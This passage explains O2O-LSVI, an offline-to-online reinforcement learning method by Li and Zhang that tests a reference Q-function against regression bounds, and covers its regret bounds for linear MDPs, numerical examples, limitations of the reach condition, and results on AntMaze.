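O2O-LSVI computes upper and lower bounds by unweighted regression and uses them to test Q_ref. If both bounds lie within ν/2 of Q_ref at some state-action pair, then so does Q\*, and the gap assumption implies that Q_ref equals Q\* at that pair. The agent then uses Q_ref in place of the upper bound. Suppose ν = 0.2 and Q_ref is 0.675 for going right. With bounds of 0.54 and 0.81, the test fails and the agent uses 0.81. With bounds of 0.6 and 0.76, the test succeeds and the agent uses 0.675. The bounds only have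 to be accurate enough to detect an error of size ν, which may take far less data than reaching the target accuracy.

For linear MDPs, the regret is of order

H²d³/ν + d^(3/2)·H·√(ρK),

or d^(3/2)·H·√K if that is smaller. With d = H = 10, ν = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, an average loss of at most 0.01 takes about 140 million episodes, compared with a billion for LSVI-UCB, ignoring constants and logarithms. For very small target losses, the ratio approaches ρ. The leading term is then 32√K, which MQL-UCB achieves without a pretrained Q-function, though with a much larger lower-order term. Li and Zhang leave the combination with variance weighting to future work.

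The condition on ρ is restrictive because it applies to every policy, including those chosen to reach the errors. In the two-step example, suppose Q_ref is wrong only about the worse action in B. An agent can go left, reach B with certainty and take that action, so ρ = 1 and the guarantee is no better than without Q_ref. With a fixed initial state, a single wrong value at the first step has the same effect. The condition is more useful when the agent can reach the errors only by chance.

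Li and Zhang give missing offline coverage as an example of the gap condition. With unlimited data, a pessimistic estimate can be exact at the pairs in the dataset and zero at all others, where its errors are large if rewards are never close to zero. With finite data, the estimates at covered pairs are also slightly wrong. If these errors are at most τ, where τ is at most ν/2, the regret bound grows by a term of order HKτ. For H = 10 and τ = 0.001, this adds about 0.01 per episode, however long the agent continues to learn. The agent needs the value of ν for the test, but not the value of τ.

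In a small simulated linear MDP, O2O-LSVI had 15.6% less regret than LSVI-UCB. A neural-network version matched or exceeded the methods Li and Zhang compared it with on AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot must navigate a maze.
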